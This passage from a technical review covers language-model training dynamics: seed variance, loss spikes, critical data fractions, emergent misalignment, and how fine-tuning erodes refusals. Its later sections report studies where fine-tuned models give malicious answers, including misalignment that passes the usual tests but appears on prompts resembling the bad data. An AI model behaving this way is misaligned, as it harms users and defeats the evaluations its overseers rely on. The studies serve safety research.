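In real models, different basins sometimes correspond to different behaviour. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) studied BERT models fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the data and the initial weights of the final layer. They fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and high barriers between the two groups.

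The groups had learned different strategies. Models in one group tended to label a sentence as following from another if it used the same words, so they might label "The dog was scared by the cat" as following from "The dog scared the cat". Models in the other group relied more on syntax. This difference was not obvious from standard test scores. Juneja and colleagues found it using sentence pairs designed so that relying on shared words gives the wrong answer. A model's basin predicted its strategy much better than the model's sharpness did. On a second task, identifying duplicate questions, models near the centre of a basin became more firmly settled in it as training continued.

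Two copies with similar losses can also behave very differently. Liu and colleagues found that, from one sensitive checkpoint, a tiny change to the weights changed 35.7% of the model's top predictions for the next token after 200 more training steps, while the loss barely changed. On a sample of 200 questions about physical common sense, 28 answers changed but accuracy stayed at 56%. Many of the changed predictions were near ties, where a slight change in probabilities puts a different token first. In longer generated texts, one changed token alters everything after it, and less than 1% of the texts remained identical.

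This extreme result came from a small model in the middle of pretraining. When Liu and colleagues continued training OLMo-2-1B, similar perturbations changed only about 2% of top predictions, though more than a third of the generated texts differed. Neither experiment involved fine-tuning on a new task.

Models that behave alike may also respond differently to further training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) gave two models different data in the final part of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, the models refused harmful requests about equally often, but the same later training reduced one model's refusals more than the other's.

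### How much results vary between fine-tuning seeds

Repeating ordinary fine-tuning with different seeds directly measures how much behaviour varies, but it cannot separate the model's sensitivity from the effect of data order, which keeps differing throughout training. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* reports how often pairs of models fine-tuned from RoBERTa-large, a variant of BERT, gave the same answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy hardly varied between seeds, yet two models disagreed on about 5% of the questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, they disagreed on 21%.

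The spread between copies depends on what researchers measure. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using three seeds and otherwise identical settings. All three models reasoned almost entirely in Greek, so the fine-tuning looked highly predictable by that measure, but their average accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In one comparison, changing the seed lowered the share of true statements that a model recognised as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead.

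*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) found that DPO generally made results less dependent on the seed. It suggests that GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, may add variation because the model trains on answers it samples itself. By contrast, the seed of the later training mattered little in Chang and colleagues' safety-trained models, and two copies of the same base model were vulnerable to almost the same jailbreaks.

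None of these studies compares the spread of base models trained nearer to and farther from an instability boundary, and such a comparison would need many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that, with the variation they saw, detecting a 3.2-point difference in average accuracy would take about 40 seeds per setting. The number needed to compare two spreads follows from a similar calculation. If scores are normally distributed, the logarithm of a standard deviation estimated from n runs has a variance of about 1/(2(n − 1)). To detect a doubling of the spread with 90% power at the usual 5% level, a researcher would need

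n ≈ 1 + ((1.96 + 1.28)/ln 2)² ≈ 23

runs from each base model. The number could be higher if most runs agree and an occasional one fails badly, as may have happened with the Greek models.

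## Loss spikes in training records and ablations

Few developers can afford to fine-tune every candidate checkpoint dozens of times, but they can check the training record for loss spikes, the most obvious sign of instability. Whether a past spike matters for later fine-tuning depends partly on its cause and on whether that cause is still present in the finished model.

### Adam's delayed response

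Adam divides each weight's step by √v, where v is a running average of that weight's squared gradients. At each step, v becomes

β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²,

where g is the current gradient. The average reaches back about 1,000 steps at β₂ = 0.999, a common default, and about 20 steps at 0.95. Suppose v is 1 and the gradient suddenly jumps to 10. At β₂ = 0.999, √v rises only to 1.05, so Adam hardly shortens its step in response. At 0.95, √v rises to 2.44.

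Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, showed how this delay can cause a spike. They trained a single weight θ on the loss ½θ², which has the same curvature everywhere, so a sharper region could not be the cause. As θ neared zero, where the loss is lowest, its gradients shrank and v decayed, so a gradient of the same size produced a larger step. At iteration 782, the rescaled curvature crossed the stability threshold. The gradients began to grow, but they were still tiny compared with the older ones in the average, so v kept falling and the instability got worse. The gradients did not become large enough to raise v until iteration 845, after which the loss recovered.

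With β₁ = 0.6 and β₂ = 0.5, v followed the gradient closely, and the loss only oscillated. This suggests that the loss oscillates slightly when the optimiser corrects a crossing of the stability threshold at once, as in ordinary training at the edge of stability, and spikes when the crossing lasts.

The delay also seems to matter in real language models. Bai and colleagues trained a 187-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens and found that lowering β₂ from 0.999 to 0.9 or 0.85 made spikes rarer. Their proofs cover only the single-weight case, but the researchers expect the delay and the shape of the loss landscape to act together in large models.

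### Growing logits and limited precision

Another cause lies in the model's output layer, which gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Only the differences between logits affect the model's predictions, so adding 100 to every logit does not change the predictions.

*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) describes how Adam can nevertheless push all the logits in one direction. The gradients for the output layer sum to zero across the vocabulary, but Adam rescales them by different amounts for frequent and rare tokens. For example, gradients of 2, −1 and −1 for three tokens sum to zero, but dividing them by 2, 1 and 0.5 gives 1, −1 and −2, which sum to −2. Over many steps, such updates can add up to a large drift.

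This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but developers usually train language models partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Logits of 0.2 and 0.7 remain distinct in this format. If both drift up by 256, they round to the same number, because the format contains only even integers between 256 and 512. The rounded logits make the two tokens equally likely, when the second should be 1.65 times as likely as the first.

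Chen and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the precision of the output layer in 28-million-parameter models, trained at a deliberately high learning rate for about 28 times the usual number of tokens. Logits grew at every precision. The model with an output layer entirely in bfloat16 failed first, the one with mixed precision failed later, and the one with a 32-bit output layer stayed stable. Training the output layer with stochastic gradient descent and momentum instead of Adam also prevented the failure, even in mixed precision. These results are good evidence that low precision causes this kind of instability, which they call a time-bomb spike because the loss rises late in training and never recovers.

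The loss curve can look normal before such a failure. Two 404-million-parameter models followed nearly the same curve for most of a 96-billion-token run, until the one with the higher learning rate began to deteriorate. A developer could therefore save a healthy-looking checkpoint whose logits had already drifted far. This drift is in the weights, so it would carry over into fine-tuning, unlike a problem in the optimiser's running averages. It is unclear whether a short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate would trigger the failure.

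### Brief spikes, wide spikes and their outcomes

Spikes also differ in how long they last and how they affect the model. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant Group's report on its Ling models, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and hardly affect performance, from wide ones, which can destabilise the model and sometimes bring benchmark scores close to random guessing. The Ling models are mixtures of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network, and a wide spike can also unbalance the load across these parts. The first major spike in the older K2 model lasted about 34 checkpoints, so it was certainly wide by this standard.

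When the loss spiked, the Ling team skipped the affected update and returned its data to a later batch. If the spike persisted, they lowered the learning rate for that step. They saw no wide spikes in the resulting run, but they do not report how many steps separate a narrow spike from a wide one, or how much each kind lowered the final scores.

Bai and colleagues instead classified spikes by how training loss and test loss changed. They trained a small Transformer on 1,800 short sequences, tested it on 200 others, and found four outcomes.

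| Outcome | Before the spike | After the spike |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Both losses are falling | Both resume their fall |
| Benign | Training loss is very low, test loss is high | Test loss falls quickly |
| Malignant | Both losses are low | Training loss keeps falling, test loss stalls |
| Catastrophic | Both losses are low | Neither loss recovers |

In all four cases, the rescaled curvature along the gradient had exceeded the stability threshold, so crossing it did not by itself determine the outcome. The benign spikes occurred in models that had overfitted a tiny dataset, which is less likely in large-scale pretraining. Malignant spikes are more worrying for developers, who would mistake them for neutral ones if they watched only the training loss.

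### The training record of K2-Horizon

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, documents spikes on a much larger scale. It covers six language models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters. To count spikes in the same way for all of them, the team compared the loss at each step with its recent history:

z = (loss − median) / (1.4826 × MAD).

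The median covers a trailing window of 1% of the run, and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is the typical distance of the loss from that median. An episode begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. For instance, if the median is 0.90 and the MAD is 0.01, an episode begins when the loss exceeds about 0.974.

After a spike, the team usually resumed training from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. If that was not enough, they rolled back to an earlier one. They discarded all training after the checkpoint they resumed from. The table lists spikes on these discarded branches separately.

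| Model | Steps | Spikes in the final history | Spikes on discarded branches | Share on discarded branches | Rollbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3% | 3 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 0.4% | 1 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 21% | 43 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 5% | 13 |
| 36B | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 5 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 69% | 29 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 35% | 11 |

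In the first training phase of the 375-billion-parameter flagship model, 69% of the spike episodes were on discarded branches, so they never affected the finished model's weights. The share is this high partly because a spike that came back after a restart counted again. The other 83 episodes remained in the model's history. Half of these lasted four steps or fewer, too short to trigger the automatic monitor, which restarted training only if the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps in a row and exceeded 1.2 at least once.

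The data alone cannot explain the spikes. The 7B and 32B models saw the same batches at every step, but the 7B model had four times as many spikes in its final history. The 3.7B and 36B models also shared their batches, and had 225 and 30 spikes respectively. The models in each pair also differed in size and other settings, however. All six models used β₂ = 0.95, so a very long memory in Adam cannot be the whole explanation either. The gradient norm gave little warning, predicting a spike in the flagship only within the last ten steps before it began.

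The learning rate may explain when spikes occurred. In the 0.9B model, whose learning rate fell throughout training, 91% of spike episodes came in the first 40% of the run. In the other models, which kept a constant rate, the share was 43–67%. The flagship had twelve episodes in 57,000 steps of mid-training, when its learning rate was falling, and ten of them barely exceeded the detection threshold. This pattern fits the theory that a lower learning rate moves training away from the edge of stability, although model size and training data also differed in these comparisons.

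If so, loss spikes are a poor guide to how a model will respond to fine-tuning. A model may become more sensitive to fine-tuning once its learning rate begins to fall, as in SmolLM3, which is also when its loss curve looks smoothest.

### The spike at step 199,538

Near the end of the flagship's first phase, around step 199,555, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The K2 Team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500, but the loss spiked again at almost the same place. Over ten restarts, six attempts reached step 199,538, and five of them spiked there or within the next four steps. The team then rolled back to step 196,000, and training passed the point without a spike. Four later restarts from step 199,500 also passed it without a spike.

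Assuming the replay used the same batches, the data at step 199,538 was not enough to cause the spike. The original checkpoint at step 199,500 must have contained weights or optimiser state that made the next steps unstable. Restarting 3,500 steps earlier produced a different state at that step, possibly only because of rounding differences. The weights might have been in a sharp region, or Adam's running averages might have fallen too low. Resuming with the old weights and a fresh optimiser could have helped distinguish these explanations, but the report does not describe such a test.

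Experiments on much smaller models also suggest that the data is only part of the cause of loss spikes. Chen and colleagues found that skipping the batch that triggered a brief spike and restoring the earlier optimiser state only postponed the next spike. Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well.

After the rollback to step 196,000, new spikes appeared near steps 199,860, 199,900 and 200,520. The team resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times before a rollback to step 200,000 got training past that stretch. Rollback can get a run past one bad point without making the rest of the run stable.

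The second phase kept only the weights from the first, and used a fresh optimiser, a new warmup and a different data mix. With discarded branches counted, spikes fell from about 127 per 100,000 steps to about 45. The fresh optimiser may have helped, but so may the other changes.

None of this shows that the finished flagship is fragile. After the first phase, it trained on another 8 trillion tokens. The team then averaged four checkpoints and trained the result on about 1.9 trillion more. Any lasting effect of the trouble near step 199,538 would have had to survive all of this. The second phase also began without Adam's running averages, as fine-tuning usually does, so a problem in those averages would not have carried over directly.

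### Final quality with and without spikes

*Pangu Ultra* (2025), Huawei's report on a 135-billion-parameter model, makes a stronger claim about the harm spikes do. The Pangu team trained two 13-billion-parameter models on 300 billion tokens with identical hyperparameters. The loss spiked repeatedly in the model with the standard placement of normalisation layers, which keep the network's internal values at a steady scale. Training was much smoother in the other model, which had extra normalisation layers whose initial scale depended on the network's depth.

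| Test | Model with spikes | Model without spikes |
|---|---|---|
| English benchmarks | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Chinese benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| LAMBADA (English word prediction) | 0.675 | 0.693 |
| WPLC (Chinese word prediction) | 0.194 | 0.224 |

The Pangu team concludes that preventing spikes is crucial for a good final model. But the two models also differ in architecture, and the new normalisation could have improved learning even if neither run had spiked. Each model was trained only once. The result supports using this architecture, but does not show how much damage the spikes themselves did.

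Comparing runs with the same architecture avoids that problem. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal and colleagues repeated the pretraining of five small language models, with 14 to 410 million parameters, using nine new random seeds for each size. Most runs progressed similarly, but a few were outliers, including two 410-million-parameter runs that became unstable. A poor final score still would not prove that a spike had caused it, because the seed also changed the initial weights and the order of the data.

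A checkpoint can also be unusually weak without a loss spike. Partway through mid-training, the 3.7B K2-Horizon model's score fell by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and by about 15 points on grade-school mathematics. The training loss looked normal, and both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint tested. A developer who chose a checkpoint by loss alone could have fine-tuned this one without noticing the drop.

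### The missing fine-tuning test

None of these experiments fine-tuned matched models with and without a recovered spike. They provide no direct evidence that such a spike makes a model forget more or its fine-tuning results more variable, so a spike alone is not a reason to call a model fragile.

In theory, any effect could go in either direction. Instability can push the weights into a flatter region, as it did in Andreyev and colleagues' image classifiers, and that could reduce forgetting. A malignant spike might instead leave the model with features that generalise less well, and it is unknown how such a model would respond to new data.

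To test this directly, researchers could start two copies of a model from a checkpoint saved just before a spike, let one spike and recover, and prevent the spike in the other. Bai and colleagues stopped a spike in a small network by raising ε, a tiny constant that Adam adds to √v, to 0.1 as the spike began. Researchers would then restore the original setting, train both copies on the same data until their losses matched, and fine-tune each with many seeds. Outsiders could not easily run this test on the K2-Horizon flagship, because the K2 Team usually kept only one checkpoint in every 5,000 steps for the long term. Outsiders would probably have to produce the spikes themselves in a smaller model.

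## Data fractions near a threshold and variation between random seeds

A model learns almost nothing from some kinds of text when their share of the training data is below a critical fraction. A run can be close to this threshold even if it trains smoothly, with no loss spikes. Near the threshold, two runs that differ only in random seed can produce models with different abilities. This does not show that either model would change easily under later fine-tuning, which far fewer experiments have tested.

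### Learning almost nothing below a critical share

Gu and colleagues gave each person in their invented biographies a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. To test a model, they gave it the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the sentence with the exact fact. The jump in accuracy in their 410-million-parameter models fell between two widely spaced data mixes, but they tested 70-million-parameter models on more closely spaced mixes, with 320,000 biographies and three random seeds for each mix.

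| Share of biographies in the mix | 10–20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average recall | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Standard deviation between seeds (points) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Recall stayed flat up to a share of 25% and then climbed steeply. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained a model 16 times as long, for about 3,000 exposures to each biography, and recall was still near zero. The loss on biographies followed the same pattern, so the pattern does not come from scoring answers as right or wrong. Changing the batch size, peak learning rate or learning-rate schedule did not remove the pattern.

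Recall depends on how often each fact appears in training, so a developer can cross the threshold by deleting data. When Gu and colleagues kept 56.25% of the biographies in a 410-million-parameter model's data and repeated them more often, the model recalled 39.8% of the facts, but recall was near zero when they kept 62.5%.

### Limited capacity and the power law

Gu and colleagues explain the threshold by treating a model as having a limited capacity to store information, which training divides between biographies and web text to minimise the total loss. Suppose one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by 7 or the loss on web text by 3. If biographies make up a share r of the mix, using the unit for biographies lowers the total loss by 7r, and using it for web text lowers the total loss by 3(1 − r). Storing biographies is worthwhile only if 7r exceeds 3(1 − r), which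 happens when r is above 30%. Below that share, all the capacity goes to web text, however long training lasts.

Larger models have lower thresholds because extra capacity brings them less and less benefit on web text. If the web loss is C + AM^(−α) for a model of capacity M, one more unit lowers it by αAM^(−α−1). If each fact appears with frequency q within the biographies, one more unit spent on facts lowers the biography loss by q. Biographies become worth learning when

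rq > (1 − r)αAM^(−α−1).

For small r, the critical share is therefore about αA/(qM^(α+1)). Just above this share, the formula predicts that the capacity given to biographies rises steeply, but not in a single jump, which fits the recall figures in the table.

To test the power law, Gu and colleagues trained models of different sizes on biographies that appeared at different frequencies, and recorded the frequency at which recall dropped below 80%. The loss on web text gave α = 0.283, which predicts an exponent of 1.283. The measured exponent was 1.152. Doubling the model's size therefore cut the required frequency by a factor of about 2.2, close to the predicted 2.4.

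A data mix near the threshold for a small trial model may therefore be far above the threshold for the full-sized model. Real pretraining text also contains facts at every frequency, so any model probably has some facts just above its threshold and others just below. A model is near a critical data fraction only for a particular piece of knowledge, and it can be far from the threshold for everything else.

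### Abilities that some seeds acquire and others miss

In Gu and colleagues' experiment, the three seeds gave similar results even where recall was rising fastest. Other abilities vary much more between seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small Transformers to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful seeds rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see either a sudden breakthrough or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

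They found a similar split when they varied the data for a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Training such a model from scratch many times would have cost too much, so they reset its last attention layer and output layer to random weights and continued training on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. They ran 80 seeds for each mix.

| Share of MMLU questions | Accuracy on MMLU across 80 seeds |
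|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most seeds |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or higher |
| Above 20% | Around 25% or higher for all seeds |

Random guessing on these four-option questions scores 25%, so a model near 0% has not learned to give a valid answer. Much of the split at the 10% data share therefore reflects whether the model learned the format, more than what it knows. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B reached the upper group with every seed at the same share.

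The split remained when Zhao and colleagues measured the loss on the MMLU answers, so it is not an artefact of counting right and wrong answers. A statistical test also rejected the hypothesis that the runs formed a single group. The overall training losses, however, formed one smooth cluster, so a developer who compared the runs by training loss would not have noticed that some lacked the ability.

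More data does not always remove the variation. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained models to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Other training sentences favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of sentences favoured the correct rule, models trained with different seeds split between the two rules, and some still learned the wrong one at 100%.

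### How large the spread can be

Suppose a share p of seeds acquires an ability that is worth d points on a test, and the rest gain nothing. The average gain is pd and the average squared gain is pd², so the variance is

pd² − (pd)² = p(1 − p)d².

The standard deviation is largest at p = ½, where it equals d/2. The table shows the case where the ability adds 40 points.

| Share of seeds that succeed | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
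|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain (points) | 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Standard deviation (points) | 8.7 | 17.3 | 20.0 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Chance that three runs all agree | 86% | 44% | 25% | 44% | 86% |

At p = ½ the average gain is 20 points, but no single run gains 20. Three runs, a common number in the experiments described so far, would all give the same result a quarter of the time, hiding the variation. When only 5% of seeds succeed, or only 5% fail, three runs will usually include none of them.

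By the same formula, if 40% of seeds had learned all of Gu and colleagues' biographies and the others none, the standard deviation at an average recall of 40% would have been 49 points. It was 3.1, although average recall would not reveal whether different seeds had learned different biographies. A likely reason for the difference from MMLU is that recall is averaged across 1.6 million separate facts, five for each person, while every MMLU question depends on the single skill of answering in the right format. Developers can therefore expect the largest spread where many test questions depend on a single skill that is close to its threshold.

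### Attention patterns in Pythia

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied five sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 14 to 410 million parameters. Each size was trained ten times with different random seeds. On simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence, the ability appeared abruptly and at a different time in each run, and in some of the smaller models it never appeared. Every run at 160 million and 410 million parameters learned to continue the sequence, and larger models generally learned earlier.

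They traced the change to attention heads, the parts of the network that determine which earlier tokens feed into a prediction. For each run, they took the last checkpoint without the ability and the first one with it. Copying the attention patterns of a small set of heads from the later checkpoint into the earlier one recovered most of the difference. They had selected the heads for their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large result more likely. But they also trained small Transformers on artificial tasks where the correct pattern was known, and nudging attention towards that pattern removed the long delay before learning began.

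On this account, part of the variation between seeds comes from timing. The spread is largest if training stops when half the runs have learned the pattern, and further training shrinks it unless some runs never learn it. The evidence covers basic abilities in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and harder abilities may behave differently.

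### Emergent misalignment and the share of bad data

Fine-tuning can itself push a model across a threshold. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on insecure code, also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In practice, developers need to know how much bad data it takes to cause this.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples that mixed correct and incorrect ones. With health advice, broad misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were incorrect. With code, it took 75%, and the effect was mild. An internal feature associated with toxic characters had already become more active when 5% of the examples were incorrect, while the misalignment score was still zero.

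The threshold also depends on the test. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations instead of with secure code. They tested the models on the usual questions and on versions with prompts that resembled the coding data.

| Model | Misaligned answers, usual questions, up to 90% bad data | Prompts resembling the bad data, 20% bad data | Prompts resembling the bad data, 90% bad data |
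|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

With the other prompts, some misalignment appeared at 5% bad data, whereas even 90% looked nearly harmless on the usual questions. The share of bad data at which misalignment appears therefore depends on the data, the model and the test, so finding no misalignment on one set of questions is weak evidence that the model is far from a threshold.

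Averages can hide sharper changes on single questions. On some questions, misalignment appeared suddenly once the share of insecure code passed a certain level, while on others it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. Dubiński and colleagues trained six models with different seeds at three of the shares, and the difference between peak and trough was larger than the uncertainty. That suggests a repeatable response to the mix rather than the kind of split between seeds that Zhao and colleagues found.

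### How abrupt is the change?

In early work on emergent misalignment, Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour during fine-tuning, along with a spike in the gradient norm (the length of the gradient). Arnold and Lörch found the same year that the behaviour changed after the gradient norm peaked. If that held generally, a developer could watch for the peak and stop training before the behaviour changed.

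Later attempts make this doubtful. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, in one case with nearly the same minimal set-up as Turner and colleagues. Misalignment emerged, but the only clear spike in the gradient norm, around step 200, was one they regard as spurious. The direction of the weight updates also turned suddenly around step 200, but this did not coincide with the change in behaviour.

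In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that in most cases misalignment grew gradually as the loss on the bad data fell. They also fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model with several learning-rate schedules, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at the same or lower training loss. At least in this setting, behaviour depended on how well the model had learned the bad data, and the learning-rate schedule made little difference.

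Part of the apparent suddenness may come from the scoring. Rao and colleagues, following earlier practice, counted an answer as misaligned if a judge model gave it less than 30 out of 100 for alignment and more than 50 for coherence. If typical answers drift from 35 to 25, the average falls by only 10 points, but the misalignment rate can jump. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) notes that reported rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-offs, and that the usual tests can confuse misalignment with a general loss of ability. Any data fraction at which misalignment is said to begin should be reported with these conditions.

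### Is a finished model near a threshold easy to move?

Variation between seeds shows that the outcome of training was hard to predict, but the finished model may still be stable. Zhao and colleagues' two groups were clearly separated at some sizes and mixes, so many of the finished models there were not borderline cases. In the Pythia runs, models that acquired an ability kept it for the rest of pretraining. Neither result shows what would happen under fine-tuning on different data.

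There is better evidence about models that have just missed an ability. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open language model, on grade-school mathematics and MMLU. They described performance as

A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, B is the score of a model without the ability, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the loss below which the ability appears. Fine-tuning raised E, and more fine-tuning data raised it further. Suppose E is 1.9 for a model that only sees a few examples in its prompt, and 2.2 after fine-tuning. A checkpoint with a loss of 2.0 then gains the ability through fine-tuning, while one with a loss of 2.4 does not. Being just short of a threshold does make a model easier to push over it, provided that the new data teaches the missing ability.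 Snell and colleagues did not test whether such checkpoints also react more strongly to unrelated data.

Emergent misalignment is easy to reverse, at least on the surface, but closeness to the threshold does not seem to explain why. Wang and colleagues took a model fine-tuned only on insecure code, well past the 75% share at which misalignment had appeared. Training it on 120 examples of secure code cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. Two later results weaken the claim that reversal is easy. Rao and colleagues at first saw a model recover after about 40 good examples and then resist further bad data, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Dubiński and colleagues found that a model could pass the usual tests after 10,000 benign examples and still misbehave when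 prompts resembled the insecure code.

A model can also look safe because training stopped early. During fine-tuning, *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrained internal features linked to misalignment. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment returned when training continued, even with the restraint in place. A test after the first pass would not have shown how close the model was to changing.

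Su and Zhang (2026) came closest to testing the second claim directly, though only for single facts, in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* They fine-tuned language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on new facts after checking that the models already knew a set of other facts. They usually repeated this 32 times from the same starting weights, changing only the order of the data. For each original fact they tracked the margin, which is the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and the rival 0.3, the margin is ln(0.5/0.3), or about 0.51. The model forgets the fact when the margin falls below zero.

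Whether a fact was at risk depended on two quantities computed before the repeated runs. The first, a, is the smallest distance between the fact's margin and a boundary just above zero during a reference run. The second, R, is an upper limit on how far the margin could shift because the fact's response to the updates changes during fine-tuning. When R was smaller than a, the models forgot nothing in 44,976 combinations of a fact and a run. When R was larger, forgetting became more common as R/a grew, although most of these facts were never forgotten in any run.

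A fact close to its boundary can be easier to lose, but distance alone is only a rough guide. A rule based only on a large margin was also safe, but it covered only 12–14% of the facts, while 31% had R below a. The variation between runs was hard to predict for the facts most at risk. Where Su and Zhang's simpler bound failed, the final margin varied by a median of 14.6 times the predicted amount. They noticed this pattern only after seeing most of the data, and their confirmatory experiments contained just three such failures. They also used plain stochastic gradient descent for 40 or 80 steps and trained only a small set of added weights, so full fine-tuning with Adam might behave differently.

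How easily a model forgets an example seems to depend partly on the example and not just on the training run. *Not All Forgetting Is Equal* (2026) compared pairs of image classifiers fine-tuned with different seeds and found that their tendencies to forget particular images had correlations of 0.37 to 0.59.

A fact that appeared in the training data barely often enough for a model to learn it may well have a small margin, which would connect critical data fractions to later forgetting. Su and Zhang's experiments do not establish that connection, because they did not vary how often each fact appeared in the training data. Researchers could test it by training a model on some facts just above the critical frequency and others far above it, then repeating the same fine-tuning many times.

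## Fine-tuning tests on safety-trained models

Most of the evidence linking curvature to forgetting concerns general abilities, such as predicting web text or answering science questions. Refusals could behave differently because developers add them late in training with comparatively little data, and a small change in the probabilities of the first few words can turn a refusal into an answer. In two geometric accounts of how refusals fail, both from 2026, safety depends on a few directions in weight space, but the accounts differ on whether a safety-trained model starts in a sharp region.

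### Drift into a few sensitive directions

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines why fine-tuning a model on arithmetic often disturbs its refusals. (Max Springer, the lead author, is not the Springer of the overtraining study.) Wei and colleagues (2024) found that removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its refusals, while removing a random 3% had little effect. This suggests that refusals depend on a small number of directions in the space of weights. But a random update to a model with n weights puts only about d/n of its squared length into any given d directions. With 100 sensitive directions and a billion weights, that is one ten-millionth, so fine-tuning on arithmetic should almost never disturb refusals.

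Max Springer and colleagues measure the loss of safety by how far the fine-tuned model's answers to safety-related prompts diverge from the original model's. For a small weight change Δ, this divergence is about ½ΔᵀFΔ. F is the Fisher information matrix, which is built from the gradients of the log-probabilities of the model's answers. The expression has the same form as the earlier forgetting estimate, with F in place of the Hessian. They then assume three conditions:

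1. Nearly all the curvature in F lies in a few directions, each with a curvature of at least λ.
2. The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component in those directions.
3. The curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the path of the weights towards them.

If g and H are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start, training with very small steps for a time t moves the weights by about

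−tg + ½t²Hg.

By the second condition, the term −tg contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. By the third, Hg has a component of some length γ there, so the weights move about ½γt² into them. The loss of safety is then at least roughly

½λ(½γt²)² = λγ²t⁴/8.

A model with two weights shows how fine-tuning can damage safety even when the first step is harmless. Let the fine-tuning loss be −x − 0.1xy, and let the safety loss be ½ × 100 × y², which depends only on y. At x = y = 0, the fine-tuning gradient points along x, so the first step doesn't affect safety. As x grows, the fine-tuning gradient gains a y component, and y drifts to about 0.05t² after training time t. The safety loss is 0.125 at t = 1 and 2 at t = 2. Doubling the time multiplies the safety loss by 16, whereas it would only quadruple if the first gradient had a y component.

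The paper concludes that the loss of safety is "structurally inevitable", but the theorem applies only when the three conditions hold, and only for a short time. A fourth-power curve also starts out very flat, so it explains a failure that seems sudden after a quiet period more naturally than it explains refusals that collapse within the first five steps, which the paper cites as a motivating case.

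### How much of this the experiments test

To check the first condition, Max Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe answers and found that its eigenvalues fell off steeply. Some of this drop comes from the method, since a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues in any model. The steep fall among the largest eigenvalues is more informative because that limit doesn't explain it.

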